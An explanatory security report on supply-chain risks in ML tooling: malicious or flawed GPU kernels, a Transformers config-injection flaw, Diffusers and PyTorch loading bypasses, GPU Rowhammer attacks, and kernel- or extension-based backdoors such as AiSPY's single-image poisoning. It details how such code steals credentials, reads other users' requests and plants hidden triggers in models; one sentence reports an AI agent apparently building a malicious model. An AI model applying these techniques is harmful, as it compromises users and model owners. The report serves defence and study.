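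Hugging Face's *Use layers* illustrates the process with a layer called `SiluAndMul`. The layer splits its input into two halves, applies an activation function to the first and multiplies the result by the second, so 2,048 numbers become 1,024. As with any PyTorch layer, the calculation is in a method called `forward`. The replacement takes three steps:

1. The model's author marks the layer as replaceable and gives it a name. This does not change how the layer works.
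2. Someone, often the author of a library, writes a mapping from that name to a kernel repository and version.
3. The program calls `kernelize(model)`, which looks for marked layers, loads the matching kernels and replaces each layer's `forward` method.

From then on, the model calls the kernel's `forward` whenever it reaches that layer. One entry in the mapping can affect every `SiluAndMul` layer in the model. The publisher's host code has already run during `kernelize`, before the model receives any input.

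The layers keep their names, weights and positions. Hugging Face's *FAQ* explains that this avoids breaking programs that inspect the model, and that the original `forward` remains available in case the user wants it back. But someone who looks only at the model's structure will not see that part of it now comes from another publisher. `kernelize` logs which kernels it used, but Python hides those messages by default. A program can also list every kernel in its process with `get_loaded_kernels`, but a malicious kernel could alter the list because it runs in the same process.

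A replacement layer may contain only a `forward` method, which must accept the same inputs as the original, and two optional flags about what the layer supports. It may not have a constructor or any state of its own. Hugging Face prefers this design partly because software can check such a layer for compatibility more easily than an arbitrary one. But the library can inspect the layer only after importing the kernel, and by then the publisher's code has already run.

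An attacker can do a lot without breaking the rules. The new `forward` has to use the original layer's weights to do its job, and it could also change them. A layer without state can call a compiled library that keeps a count in its own memory, so the layer could behave differently after a certain number of calls.

A mapping may name different kernel repositories for training and inference (ordinary use of a trained model), or for different generations of GPU. If a kernel does not support training, `kernelize` normally keeps the original layer when preparing a model for training. Someone could therefore test the model in training mode and find nothing wrong without ever running the kernel that the model uses in production. Setting `use_fallback=False` makes `kernelize` raise an error instead of keeping the original layer.

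### Kernels compiled on the user's machine

Users who compile a kernel from C++ and CUDA source can read the code first, and they know that the compiled library came from that source. They still run the publisher's code, sometimes earlier than with a ready-made build, because installing a Python package from source usually runs a build script with the user's permissions. After compilation, the program imports the package and loads its library as it would with a ready-made build.

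Triton kernels are easier to read because both the host and device code are written in Python. Triton limits the operations allowed inside the function that will run on the GPU, but the rest of the file is ordinary Python, which can open files and contact servers as soon as a program imports it. A reviewer therefore needs to read the whole file.

The GPU may also run code that doesn't match the readable source. Triton compiles a function the first time a program calls it and saves the result in a cache on disk. Later runs can load the saved machine code, so anyone able to change the cache could replace the kernel without touching the source. *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) describes a defence developed by the software company Red Hat. Red Hat's modified file-handling code checks a signature before passing the saved files to the driver, and normally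 stops the program if the signature doesn't match. Red Hat could not make this work while Triton was still compiling, because moving the saved files changes the paths recorded in the cache and invalidates the signature. An operator therefore has to generate the kernels beforehand, for example in a small trial run.

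## How a model's configuration file could trigger a kernel download

Until March 2026, one entry in a model's configuration file could make Transformers download a stranger's kernel repository and import its code. This happened when a user loaded the model normally, even with `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security found the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-4372 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

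A model in the Transformers format comes with a file called `config.json`, which lists facts such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Most people think of this file as data. In this attack, it contained no code itself but named another repository that contained code.

### Three design decisions

The first decision was to have Transformers copy every entry in the file into its own configuration object, whatever the entry's name, except for a few known settings that it handled individually. Some of that object's variables were for internal use. Python programmers mark such variables with a leading underscore, but Python does not enforce the convention, so a model's author could set them through the configuration file.

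One of those variables, `_attn_implementation_internal`, records which code the model should use for attention. The developers had seen that a stranger should not control this choice, so the library replaced the public version of the setting with the user's choice when it read a configuration, and removed the internal version when it saved one. But it did not remove the internal version when reading, which was the only time a stranger could supply it.

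The third decision was to let the same setting refer to a kernel on the Hub, a feature that Hugging Face added in March 2025. If the value had the form `owner/name`, Transformers treated it as a kernel repository and passed it to the `kernels` library, which downloaded and imported the repository. Neither library checked whether the user trusted the owner. The `trust_remote_code` setting covered Python files that came with a model, but the code that loaded kernels did not check it.

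An attacker would have needed two repositories, one for the model and one for the kernel. Someone who searched the model's repository for code would have found none, and the extra entry in `config.json` would have looked like a performance option. The attacker's code would have run before `from_pretrained`, the function that loads the model, had finished.

The attack also required the `kernels` package on the victim's machine. Transformers does not install this package by default, but its full set of optional extras includes it.

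### The demonstration ran Python on the CPU

Pluto Security put its test code in the kernel repository's `__init__.py`. The code recorded the user's name and current folder, read the files that normally hold Amazon cloud keys and SSH keys, and contacted an outside website to show that it could have sent the data out. It wrote what it found to a local file.

The demonstration contained only host code, and its payload did not need a compiled library. A tool that looked for suspicious PTX or SASS would therefore have had nothing to examine. The demonstration showed that an attacker could use the kernel system to deliver ordinary malware, but it did not test what a malicious program on the GPU could do.

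The file also defined two stand-in attention functions so that the model would load without an error. These functions only raised an error when called, so the demonstration model would presumably have failed as soon as someone tried to generate text. Pluto Security also imagined a victim who tests the model and sees normal answers. For that, an attacker would have to include working attention code, which should not be difficult because good implementations are public. In either case, the attacker would already have the keys by the time the victim tried to generate text.

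### A quick fix and a late warning

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Hugging Face releases Transformers 4.56.0, the first version with the vulnerable path |
| 23 February 2026 | Pluto Security reports the flaw to huntr, a platform that collects reports of flaws in AI software |
| 2 March 2026 | A Hugging Face developer publishes the proposed fix |
| 4 March 2026 | Hugging Face releases the fix in version 5.3.0 |
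| 24 May 2026 | huntr publishes the CVE record |

A change meant to tidy up how Transformers loaded kernels introduced the vulnerable path, and the latest release contained it for 187 days. Hugging Face released a fix nine days after the first report. The fix might have come sooner, but huntr's automatic triage closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024, so Pluto Security had to contact Hugging Face through GitHub and email.

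Most users could not have known that they needed to upgrade. The release notes for 5.3.0, which Overctrl (2026) reproduces, mention "a security vulnerability" in a sentence that also covers several routine kernel fixes. They give no severity and do not say that a downloaded model could run code. The CVE record, which security teams and their scanning tools rely on, appeared 81 days later.

The proposed fix was public under the title "Fix kernels security issue" for two days before the new version came out, and any attacker who read it could have worked out the flaw.

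The late warning probably slowed the upgrade. Downloads of fixed versions did not overtake those of affected versions until 5 April. In late May, people and automated systems were still downloading affected versions 7 to 8 million times a week, about 23% of all Transformers downloads. Some users will have pinned their software to an old version for compatibility and might not have upgraded even after a prominent warning.

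### What the fix blocks

Hugging Face changed Transformers in two places. The library now skips two named entries when it copies a configuration file: `_attn_implementation_internal` and a similar internal setting for "experts", the alternative sub-networks that some models contain. It also no longer loads a kernel from outside `kernels-community` unless the user agrees. According to Pluto Security, the user agrees by setting `trust_remote_code=True`, but Hugging Face's current instructions for attention kernels use a separate setting, `allow_all_kernels`.

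The second change is more robust because it applies just before the library loads the code. If an attacker found another way to pass a repository name to the kernel loader, the loader should still reject it. The `kernels` library has since added its own check on publishers, so the original attack would now have to get past that too.

Pluto Security criticised the first change because it blocks only a list of dangerous entries. This works only if the developers think of every internal variable that an attacker could misuse, including any they add later. The researchers would prefer a list of entries that a configuration file may set, with everything else blocked. This would have stopped the attack even if nobody had noticed that the attention setting was dangerous. It would presumably be more work to maintain, since each type of model has its own settings.

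A later flaw gave some support to the researchers' wider concern. LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images, loads a second model as one of its parts. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), Transformers took the value of `trust_remote_code` for that second model from the downloaded `config.json`. The file's author could therefore allow remote code to run even if the user had explicitly refused it. Hugging Face fixed this only in version 5.5.0, so someone who had upgraded to 5.3.0 because of the kernel flaw was still exposed.

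But a list of permitted entries might not have prevented the LightGlue flaw. LightGlue's own code read that entry deliberately, so a developer writing the list could easily have included it. The problem in both cases was that a file from an unknown source could influence whether that source was trusted.

### Testing the exposure figures

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of affected Transformers versions between the release of 4.56.0 and the fix, a number SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated. The attack also required the `kernels` package, which was downloaded only about 1.7 million times over the same period, or about 0.7% as often.

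Neither number is a count of people. Hugging Face has about 18 million users, so 232 million downloads would be nearly 13 for each of them. As with the malicious models, repeated automated installs raise the count, while companies that copy one download to many machines keep it down.

The smaller figure, 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`, is the better starting point, but some of those downloads will have gone to machines with a safe version of Transformers, or without Transformers at all. About 35% of Transformers downloads in the period were of affected versions. If that share was the same on machines with `kernels`, about 600,000 of the `kernels` downloads went to vulnerable installations. The real share was probably higher, because people who try a new kernel library tend to keep their other software up to date.

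Exposure also grew during the period, as weekly downloads of `kernels` rose from about 30,000 to 270,000. The later figure is roughly 2% of the 13.7 million downloads of affected Transformers versions in their busiest week, at the beginning of February. Affected versions also remained in use after the fix. At 7 to 8 million downloads a week, they would have been downloaded another 80 to 90 million times by the time the CVE record appeared. The 232 million figure excludes these downloads.

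Pluto Security argued that the need for `kernels` "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because people install the package to run models on GPUs, and the machines they use for this are more likely to hold cloud credentials, training data and valuable models. This seems right about who the victims would have been, and a single stolen key to a company's GPU cluster could be worth more than the contents of many test machines.

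However, the requirement reduced the number of possible victims, perhaps by a factor of a hundred. The researchers also wrote that `kernels` is the default for every setup that runs models on GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. If it were true, fewer than one in a hundred downloads of affected Transformers versions would have been for such a setup. Many GPU users evidently ran Transformers without `kernels` and were not exposed to this attack.

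An attack required someone to load a malicious model on a vulnerable machine. The download figures therefore show how many installations an attacker might have reached, but they do not measure how many people came close to an attack.

### Disagreements over severity and versions

Security researchers rate flaws from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale, where 9 and above is critical. Pluto Security submitted a score of 9.6, and Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8, which counts as high. The official record, the CVE Program's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), has the lower score but still describes the flaw as "critical".

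Part of the difference arises because the official score classes the attack as local, a category that includes attacks in which the victim opens a malicious file. But the attacker could be anywhere, and the victim's computer fetched the code over the internet. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a PyTorch flaw that also requires the victim to load a malicious model file. Its ratings are the same except that it is classed as a network attack, and it scored 8.8. By that standard, 7.8 looks a little low. None of these scores depends on how many people have the software installed, so the rarity of `kernels` cannot justify the lower score.

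The sources also disagree about which versions the flaw affects. Pluto Security gives 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, whereas the CVE Program and GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) list every version before 5.3.0. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code path to a change in 4.56.0. Transformers also could not load kernels from the Hub before 4.50.0, so the earliest releases cannot have had this flaw.

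Errors in such lists matter because companies use automatic tools to check their software against them. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists versions as far back as 0.1.2 but omits 4.57.1, 4.57.3 and 4.57.6. According to Pluto Security, those three are vulnerable and among the six most-downloaded versions of all time. A tool that matched version numbers against that list alone would flag harmless old releases and miss these three. Tools that used GitLab's broader range would catch all three.

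### Whether anyone used it

No attack using this flaw appears to have been publicly reported. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded the flaw's exploitation status as "none" on 26 May. That was two days after the CVE record appeared, so the status is weak evidence about what happened later.

The malicious models found since then worked differently. The fake Llama model from November, which an AI agent had apparently built, also misused `config.json`, but ThreatRoundup explains that the file directed Transformers to Python code in the model's own repository. This documented feature works only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. By November, the kernel flaw had been fixed for eight months, so an attacker who wanted many victims had good reason to use another method.

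An attack before March could easily have gone unnoticed, because Transformers showed no warning and the attacker could have deleted both repositories afterwards. The victim's computer might still have a copy of the configuration file, so Pluto Security advises people to search their saved files for `_attn_implementation_internal`. Transformers removes that entry when it saves a configuration, so a downloaded configuration should not normally contain it.

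### Other safe settings that failed

PyTorch had a similar problem a year earlier. Many model files use pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when a program opens the file. PyTorch therefore added a setting, `weights_only=True`, which was meant to load a model's numbers without running anything else, and its documentation described loading this way as safe. In April 2025, Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could still run commands, as OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) records. PyTorch fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, in version 2.6.0.

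The weak point was TorchScript, a format for saving a model together with its program. According to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a summary of a talk on the flaw, PyTorch handled these files in a separate part of its code that had more than 2,000 built-in operations. Two of those operations could read and write files on the user's disk. As with the kernel loader in Transformers, the protection covered the familiar way to run code but missed another. In the PyTorch flaw from January 2026, by contrast, the protected path itself failed to check its input properly and could corrupt the program's memory.

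Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives Zhou's flaw a score of 9.8, two points more than the kernel flaw, although in both cases someone has to load a malicious model. The higher score is based on a network attack that needs no action by the victim. The gap therefore reflects how people filled in the scoring form at least as much as the danger.

The image-generation library Diffusers had three flaws of this kind. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) traced all three to a design in which the library checked for custom code while downloading a model, then decided separately which code to load. To exploit this, an attacker had to get the library to load code that the check had missed.

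- **CVE-2026-44827** came from a file name. If the user had not asked for custom code, the second step turned Python's word for "nothing" into a name and looked for a file called `None.py`. The check did not look for that file, so any code in it ran without consent.
- **CVE-2026-45804** was a matter of timing. The library fetched the configuration file, checked it, and then fetched the rest of the repository in a second request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could slip in code after the check.
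- **CVE-2026-44513** covers three cases in which the check looked at the wrong repository or did not happen. In two of them the user loaded a model from a local folder, so the library skipped the download step and the check inside it.

The timing attack would have been hard to aim at one person because the gap was only about 0.3 seconds. But an attacker who controlled a popular model could have tried repeatedly. If the model had 100,000 new downloads a day, spread evenly, the attacker would have caught about one user for every three attempts. Anyone who started a download while the altered version was up would have been asked for consent as usual, so frequent attempts would have attracted attention. Users could avoid the problem by naming an exact commit, because both requests then fetched the same version.

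Hugging Face fixed all three flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May. The researchers published their full account on 27 July, so users had almost three months to upgrade before the details were widely known.

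They also found a timing problem in Transformers. After a user agreed to run a model's code, the library could download a newer version than the one it had examined, print a warning and run the new version anyway. In September, CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) described a milder mistake in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. For one type of script, the library saved a stranger's Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent, though it did not run the file unless the user agreed.

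## What code on the GPU can reach

All the attacks described so far relied on host code. If a package's Python wrapper and compiled host library were clean and only its device code were malicious, that code could do no harm until the program called the operator. Even then, it would have no ordinary access to files or the network. But it could use the GPU's memory and processors, and one process often holds both a company's model and the requests of everyone using it.

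### Inside one process

Each process that uses an NVIDIA GPU has its own address space on the card, as Lin, Yan and colleagues explain in *GPUBreach* (2026). NVIDIA's driver creates page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in the GPU's physical memory. If a kernel uses an address that isn't in its process's tables, the GPU stops it with an error.

No such barriers separate the arrays of a single process. Every thread can use global memory, the large area that holds weights and inputs. *GPUArmor* (2025), a study by Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues at NVIDIA, reports that CUDA does not check whether a thread stays within the array the programmer intended. A malicious ReLU kernel could therefore read past the end of its input. PyTorch reserves GPU memory in large blocks and divides them among arrays, so the next address will often belong to another array, and reading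 it will cause no error.

The attacker would still have to work out what the numbers mean. For a popular model, they could first study the memory layout on their own machine. A different batch size or software version might change that layout, though.

Some malicious kernels would not need to search memory for users' data, because the serving program gives them its location. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, keeps intermediate results for all current requests in one pool of GPU memory. It gives the attention kernel the address of the pool and a table showing which blocks belong to which request. The kernel is supposed to read only the blocks it needs for each user, but a malicious one could read them all.

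To steal this data, the attacker would also need host code to send it off the GPU. Clean host code already sends answers to users, so an attacker who was also a customer could, in principle, send a request containing a trigger and receive part of someone else's conversation in the answer. There seems to be no public demonstration of this with a downloaded kernel. It would be difficult, because the data would have to survive the model's remaining layers or the kernel would have to find the memory that holds the final output.

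Wasting computing time is much easier. A kernel could repeat its calculations or never finish, and a GPU that isn't driving a display normally has no time limit on kernels. Device code could also do the arithmetic for mining cryptocurrency, but a miner has to fetch work and report results over the network, so it needs host code too.

A kernel can crash the job just by accessing an invalid address. CUDA then refuses further work from that process, and the operator has to restart it. Users lose any requests that were in progress.

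### When the GPU can use host memory

A GPU has no operating system for an attacker's code to call, as Miele pointed out in *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA* (2015). A kernel therefore cannot open a file by name, but it can read the file's contents if the program has put them in memory that the GPU can access.

Programs often share some host memory with the GPU to avoid copying data by hand. With unified memory, for example, the CPU and GPU use the same addresses, and the driver moves data to whichever processor needs it. A malicious kernel could read or change anything the program had placed in this shared memory.

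Some Linux systems go further with heterogeneous memory management, which lets the GPU use ordinary host memory belonging to the same process, even if the programmer never set that memory aside for sharing. A malicious kernel might then find an access token in the Python process's environment variables. It might also alter an address that tells the CPU which function to run next, and so take control of host code that was clean when the user loaded it. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) had warned that shared memory would make GPU memory errors more dangerous to the CPU.

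Someone assessing a kernel therefore needs to know how the machine shares memory between the CPU and GPU. The same device code could be confined to GPU memory on one server but able to reach the Python process's secrets on another.

### Sharing a GPU between processes

By default, processes that share a GPU take turns running on it (time-slicing). Each process uses its own page tables, so its kernels should not be able to read another process's data.

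Older cards sometimes left a program's data in GPU memory after the program finished. Mittal and colleagues describe experiments in which the next program asked for the same amount of memory and found the first program's data still in it. In the GPUBreach tests on a newer card, NVIDIA's software overwrote freed memory with zeros, which would have prevented this simple kind of theft.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run kernels at the same time, so that less of the card is idle. On cards older than the Volta generation of 2017, these processes shared one address space, and a stray write could change another program's data. Newer cards give each process its own address space, but a fatal error in one process can still stop the others, so MPS suits programs whose owners trust each other.

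Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides some data-centre cards, such as the A100 and H100, into as many as seven parts, each with its own processors and its own share of the memory and cache. A crash in one part should leave the rest running. MIG provides stronger separation than time-slicing or MPS.

None of these arrangements separates users whose requests go to the same process. Even if a company gave its model server its own MIG partition, a malicious attention kernel in that server could still read every request.

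### Honest kernels with exploitable bugs

An attacker can sometimes gain the same access through a kernel whose author meant no harm. If the kernel has a memory error, a specially chosen input may make it write outside its array. The attacker needs a way to send inputs, which may just be an account with the service, but does not need to publish anything, so checking the publisher's identity would not help.

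Such errors are easy to make. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) attributes them to programmers having to manage data placement and movement by hand. In the earlier ReLU example, forgetting the test `if (i < n)` would cause one.

Miele tested what an attacker could do with such an error on a GTX Titan Black, using two small programs written to be vulnerable. An oversized input overwrote an address in GPU memory, and the card ran a function meant only for administrators. Miele also tried and failed to make the GPU run new code hidden in the input, and concluded that the card kept code and data separate. Miele found no concrete threat to real software.

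*Hacking Neural Networks* (2019) described a simpler attack. An image and the neural network that classifies it can sit near each other in global memory, so an image that overflows its array can overwrite the network. Changing the weights is enough to change the network's answers, so the attacker doesn't have to run any new code.

Later research overturned Miele's reassuring result about injected code. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) found that overflows on modern GPUs can let an attacker inject code as well as misuse existing code. The GPUBreach tests, which found kernels' machine code stored in global memory, are consistent with this. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) also studied the misuse of existing code on NVIDIA GPUs and called for stronger protection.

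It is less clear how many real kernels an attacker could exploit this way. One well-known method overwrites a return address, which tells a thread where to continue after a function ends. According to GPU-Fuzz, these addresses are stored in local memory, which is private to each thread. But Ibn Ziad and colleagues examined 28 kernels from real applications and found that none used local memory. Compilers usually merge small GPU functions into one and keep their variables in registers, which removes many opportunities for this method. Those 28 kernels came from scientific computing, graphics and mobile networks, so the result may not apply to AI kernels. It is also not evidence against the image attack, which uses global memory.

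A malicious publisher could exploit this uncertainty by leaving a memory error in a kernel on purpose. The kernel would give correct results in normal use, and only someone who knew about the error would send the input that triggered it. A reviewer who found the error would have trouble proving it was deliberate.

### Breaking the separation between processes

Page tables separate processes only as long as the tables are correct. Since 2025, researchers have shown that a program can sometimes corrupt them through an effect called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows. Reading some rows extremely often can drain charge from a neighbouring row and flip bits there, even if that row belongs to another process.

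Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They turned off error correction (ECC), tested four sections of the memory and found eight bit flips. A single flip could lower the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80%, because it hit the bit that most affects the size of a 16-bit number, which turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

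This attack is useful when the model belongs to another process on the same card. A malicious kernel in the model's own process would not need it, because it could overwrite the weight directly.

GPUBreach used bit flips to corrupt page tables instead. Lin and colleagues spent about 21 hours searching six sections of an A6000's memory, again with ECC off, and found 34 flips, nine of them suitable for the attack. With one of these, an ordinary user's program gained access to all the GPU's memory in an average of 17 seconds and could then steal another process's data. In 44 of 1,000 attempts, the researchers recovered a secret encryption key that stayed in memory for less than a millisecond. They also copied a language model's weights.

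The same program then gained root (administrator) access to the computer. The computer's IOMMU, hardware that limits the host memory a device can use, was switched on. But the GPU still had to exchange messages with NVIDIA's driver, and the driver used several values in them without checking them. The researchers exploited this to make the driver overwrite protected host memory.

GPUBreach can run under time-slicing or MPS. The researchers did not establish whether it works under MIG, which is mostly available on cards with HBM, a different type of memory. The attack does not work where an operator has disabled unified memory, as on some virtual GPUs.

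NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 with a notice recommending ECC, according to The Hacker News in *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). After learning of GPUBreach that November, the company said it might update the notice. ECC stopped both attacks, but it can slow the affected cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers renting out these cards with ECC off by default.

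The advice was soon outdated. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more bit flips by concentrating reads on the rows next to the target. On the A6000 with ECC off, this cut the whole attack from almost 22 hours to about a minute.

With so many flips, some fell too close together for ECC to correct. On these cards, ECC can correct one wrong bit in 16 bytes and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error, and ECC then changes the data to another wrong value. In tests on the A6000 with ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it missed.

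The attacker could take full control of the computer using either a missed error or a detected one. The attack with a missed error worked even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the card stops all its kernels, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, which gave the attack enough time if the IOMMU was off. In either case, the attacker first had to spend about four days looking for suitable weak spots.

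| Attack | NVIDIA cards with bit flips | ECC | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Made a model inaccurate |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | Full control of the computer |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | On and off for the A6000, off for the others | Full control of the A6000 computer with ECC on |

Lin and colleagues tested ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports that they took control with ECC on using all four. The article also raises the possibility of an attack on the A100, a data-centre card with HBM memory. Lin and colleagues argue that three-bit errors would be dangerous there, but they found no bit flips on any of the HBM, newer GDDR6 or GDDR6X cards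 they tested.

NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026. It recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and choosing data-centre cards where security matters most, according to OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power among researchers. A driver update won't fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

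Downloaded device code could not carry out GPUBreach or the GPUThor takeover by itself. Both attacks need the host to reserve and release GPU memory in a particular order, so that a page table ends up in vulnerable memory. A package with clean host code would not do this. Crashing a card with ECC errors should be easier, since the attacker doesn't need to control where the page tables go. On the A6000, GPUThor caused about one such crash an hour, and each one stopped every process on the card. But a malicious kernel can crash its own job far more simply, so ECC crashes would mainly interest an attacker who wanted to disrupt other users.

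### What device code adds to an attack

An attacker who already controls host code gains little by adding malicious device code. Host code can steal files and keys, and it can copy the model's weights and users' requests from the GPU with ordinary PyTorch functions. Host code is also quicker to write than device code and works with any GPU.

Device code can help hide an attack. Mittal and colleagues noted that antivirus programs could not inspect the GPU's undocumented machine language, and described how malware could use a GPU to unpack encrypted code. Most of their examples still needed host code. In one real case, someone hid a bitcoin miner in software from ESEA, a video-game service, and it overheated players' computers by overloading their GPUs. Device code is better suited to changing a model's answers, because the GPU already computes them and the CPU doesn't have to do anything unusual.

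On a shared server with a vulnerable card, the Rowhammer attacks could let an attacker in one customer's container reach the whole computer and every other customer's data. Gaining root matters less on a single-user workstation, where the attacker's host code can usually read the user's files already.

Device code matters most when the operator has restricted the host code, for example by running the model without saved keys or a network connection. These restrictions prevent much of what a malicious host library could do. But the kernel still needs access to the model's data, and an attacker can misuse that access without opening a file.

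## Changing a model's outputs from inside its computation

A model's weight file contains the numbers that the model learned in training, and kernels do the arithmetic with them. If a kernel does the wrong arithmetic, the model gives wrong answers even when the weight file is exactly the one its publisher released. The file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, will still match the published value, and tools that search the weights for signs of tampering won't find any.

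Users would soon notice a kernel that was always wrong, so an attacker would probably use a backdoor. Let x stand for everything the program passes to the kernel, and f(x) for the correct result. Let T(x) be a test that gives 1 if the attacker's trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The malicious kernel K then works like this:

```
K(x) = f(x)   if T(x) = 0
K(x) = g(x)   if T(x) = 1
```

Here g(x) is the result the attacker wants. Without the trigger, the kernel returns the same result as a benign one, so comparing its results with PyTorch's doesn't reveal the attack unless a test includes the trigger.

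In this definition, x is the input to a single operator, which is usually very different from the prompt the user typed. The attacker has to write T using only what that operator receives.

### What a kernel sees of a prompt

A program that handles a prompt's text can look for a trigger with an ordinary word search. Kernels run later, after the text has been converted to numbers. The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one an ID number. The model then replaces each ID with a list of numbers from a table in its weights, often several thousand numbers long. The layers pass only these lists to one another.

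A normalisation kernel receives one list of numbers per token, together with the layer's scaling weights, and brings the numbers into a standard range. An attention kernel receives three lists per token, called the query, key and value. It compares queries with keys to calculate how much of each token's value to mix into the others. Neither kernel normally receives the text or the token IDs.

An attacker could still recognise a particular word in the first layer. In many current language models, the first normalisation kernel gets each token's list of numbers straight from the embedding table, so the same token always arrives as the same numbers. Anyone who knows which public model the victim uses can look those numbers up in advance. Recognising a word is harder after the first layer because attention has mixed in information from the surrounding words, so "bank" has different numbers in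 a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

An attacker might instead want a trigger that depends on the prompt's meaning, such as any question about a certain company. The first layers don't yet represent what the prompt is about. Later layers do, but differently in each model, so the attacker would have to record those layers' outputs for many prompts on the victim's model, train a small classifier on them and build it into the kernel. The classifier might stop working if the victim fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own data). It would also slow down the kernel, which people download for its speed.

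A malicious normalisation kernel would also face practical difficulties. A model typically calls the same normalisation kernel in every layer, so the kernel would have to work out which layer it was in, perhaps from the scaling weights. It would also have to remember earlier tokens to recognise a phrase, because a model normally processes one new token at a time while writing an answer. An attention kernel already receives the stored keys and values of earlier tokens.

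### AiSPY, a malicious runtime extension

*(A)iSpy*, which Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues presented in July 2026, contains the most detailed demonstration of malicious code inside a model's computation. They built the attack, AiSPY, for two runtimes (programs that execute models), Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and NVIDIA's TensorRT. Runtimes accept extensions from other developers because no runtime can support every kind of chip by itself. In the paper's scenario, a victim installs a package advertised as speeding up training, and the package registers itself as an extension. It has the user's ordinary permissions, but it only reads and changes the model's numbers and does not open files or network connections.

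How much an extension can reach depends on the software:

| Software | What a malicious extension can reach |
|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime, during training | Weights and gradients (the numbers that determine how each weight will change), just before each update |
| PyTorch | Similar data, but only through hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls at set points |
| TensorRT, when the model is in use | The inputs that the extension's own operator declares |

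The main experiment attacked an image classifier during training. In an ordinary data-poisoning attack, someone adds images with a small mark and a false label to a public dataset, and a model trained on the dataset learns to connect the mark with the label. This usually takes a lot of images, perhaps 5 to 10% of the dataset. With AiSPY, one image was enough:

1. An accomplice takes an image with the mark and the false label, adds a faint noise pattern, and gets it into the training data.
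2. The extension compares every training image x with the pattern c by calculating (x·c)/(c·c), where the dot means multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results. This gives about 0 for an ordinary image and about 0.05, the strength of the pattern, for the poisoned one.
3. The extension subtracts the pattern, so that the model learns the mark and not the noise.
4. It adds the image to the next 200 batches of training data and multiplies the resulting gradients by five.

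The last step makes the poisoned image count about a thousand times as much as it normally would. Rahaman and colleagues describe this as raising the poisoned share of the data from 0.02% to 20%. Those percentages fit a dataset of 5,000 images, but CIFAR-10, the smallest dataset they used, normally has 50,000 training images. One image would then be 0.002% of the data, and the last step would raise its share to 2%. This discrepancy affects their explanation of why the attack works more than it affects the measured results.

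As a baseline, the researchers trained the same image classifier, ResNet-18, on the same single poisoned image without AiSPY. They tried two marks, a white square and a slight warping of the whole image. These runs used a Python script that imitated the extension. The table shows how often the trained model gave a marked image the attacker's label, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | White square, without AiSPY | White square, with AiSPY | Warping, without AiSPY | Warping, with AiSPY |
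|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

The paper's summary reports a success rate of over 97% on all three datasets, but the measurements reach that level only on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded about as often when the researchers built it into ONNX Runtime itself, with rates from 92.8% on ImageNet to 97.1% on CIFAR-10. AiSPY evaded the malware scanners the researchers tried and, with a suitable choice of mark, also evaded the tools for inspecting training data and finished models.

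This attack does change the trained weights. The owner can't detect the change by checking a hash, because no clean version of the finished model ever existed to compare it with. Removing the extension afterwards would not remove the backdoor.

AiSPY could also damage a model without an accomplice. Adding noise to the gradients late in training lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points across nine combinations of model and dataset, a drop the model's owner would probably blame on poor settings or bad luck. In a cruder attack, AiSPY chose 25 weights using information gathered during training and reversed their signs, which reduced one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 89% to 0.5%.

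### Stealing the settings of a training run

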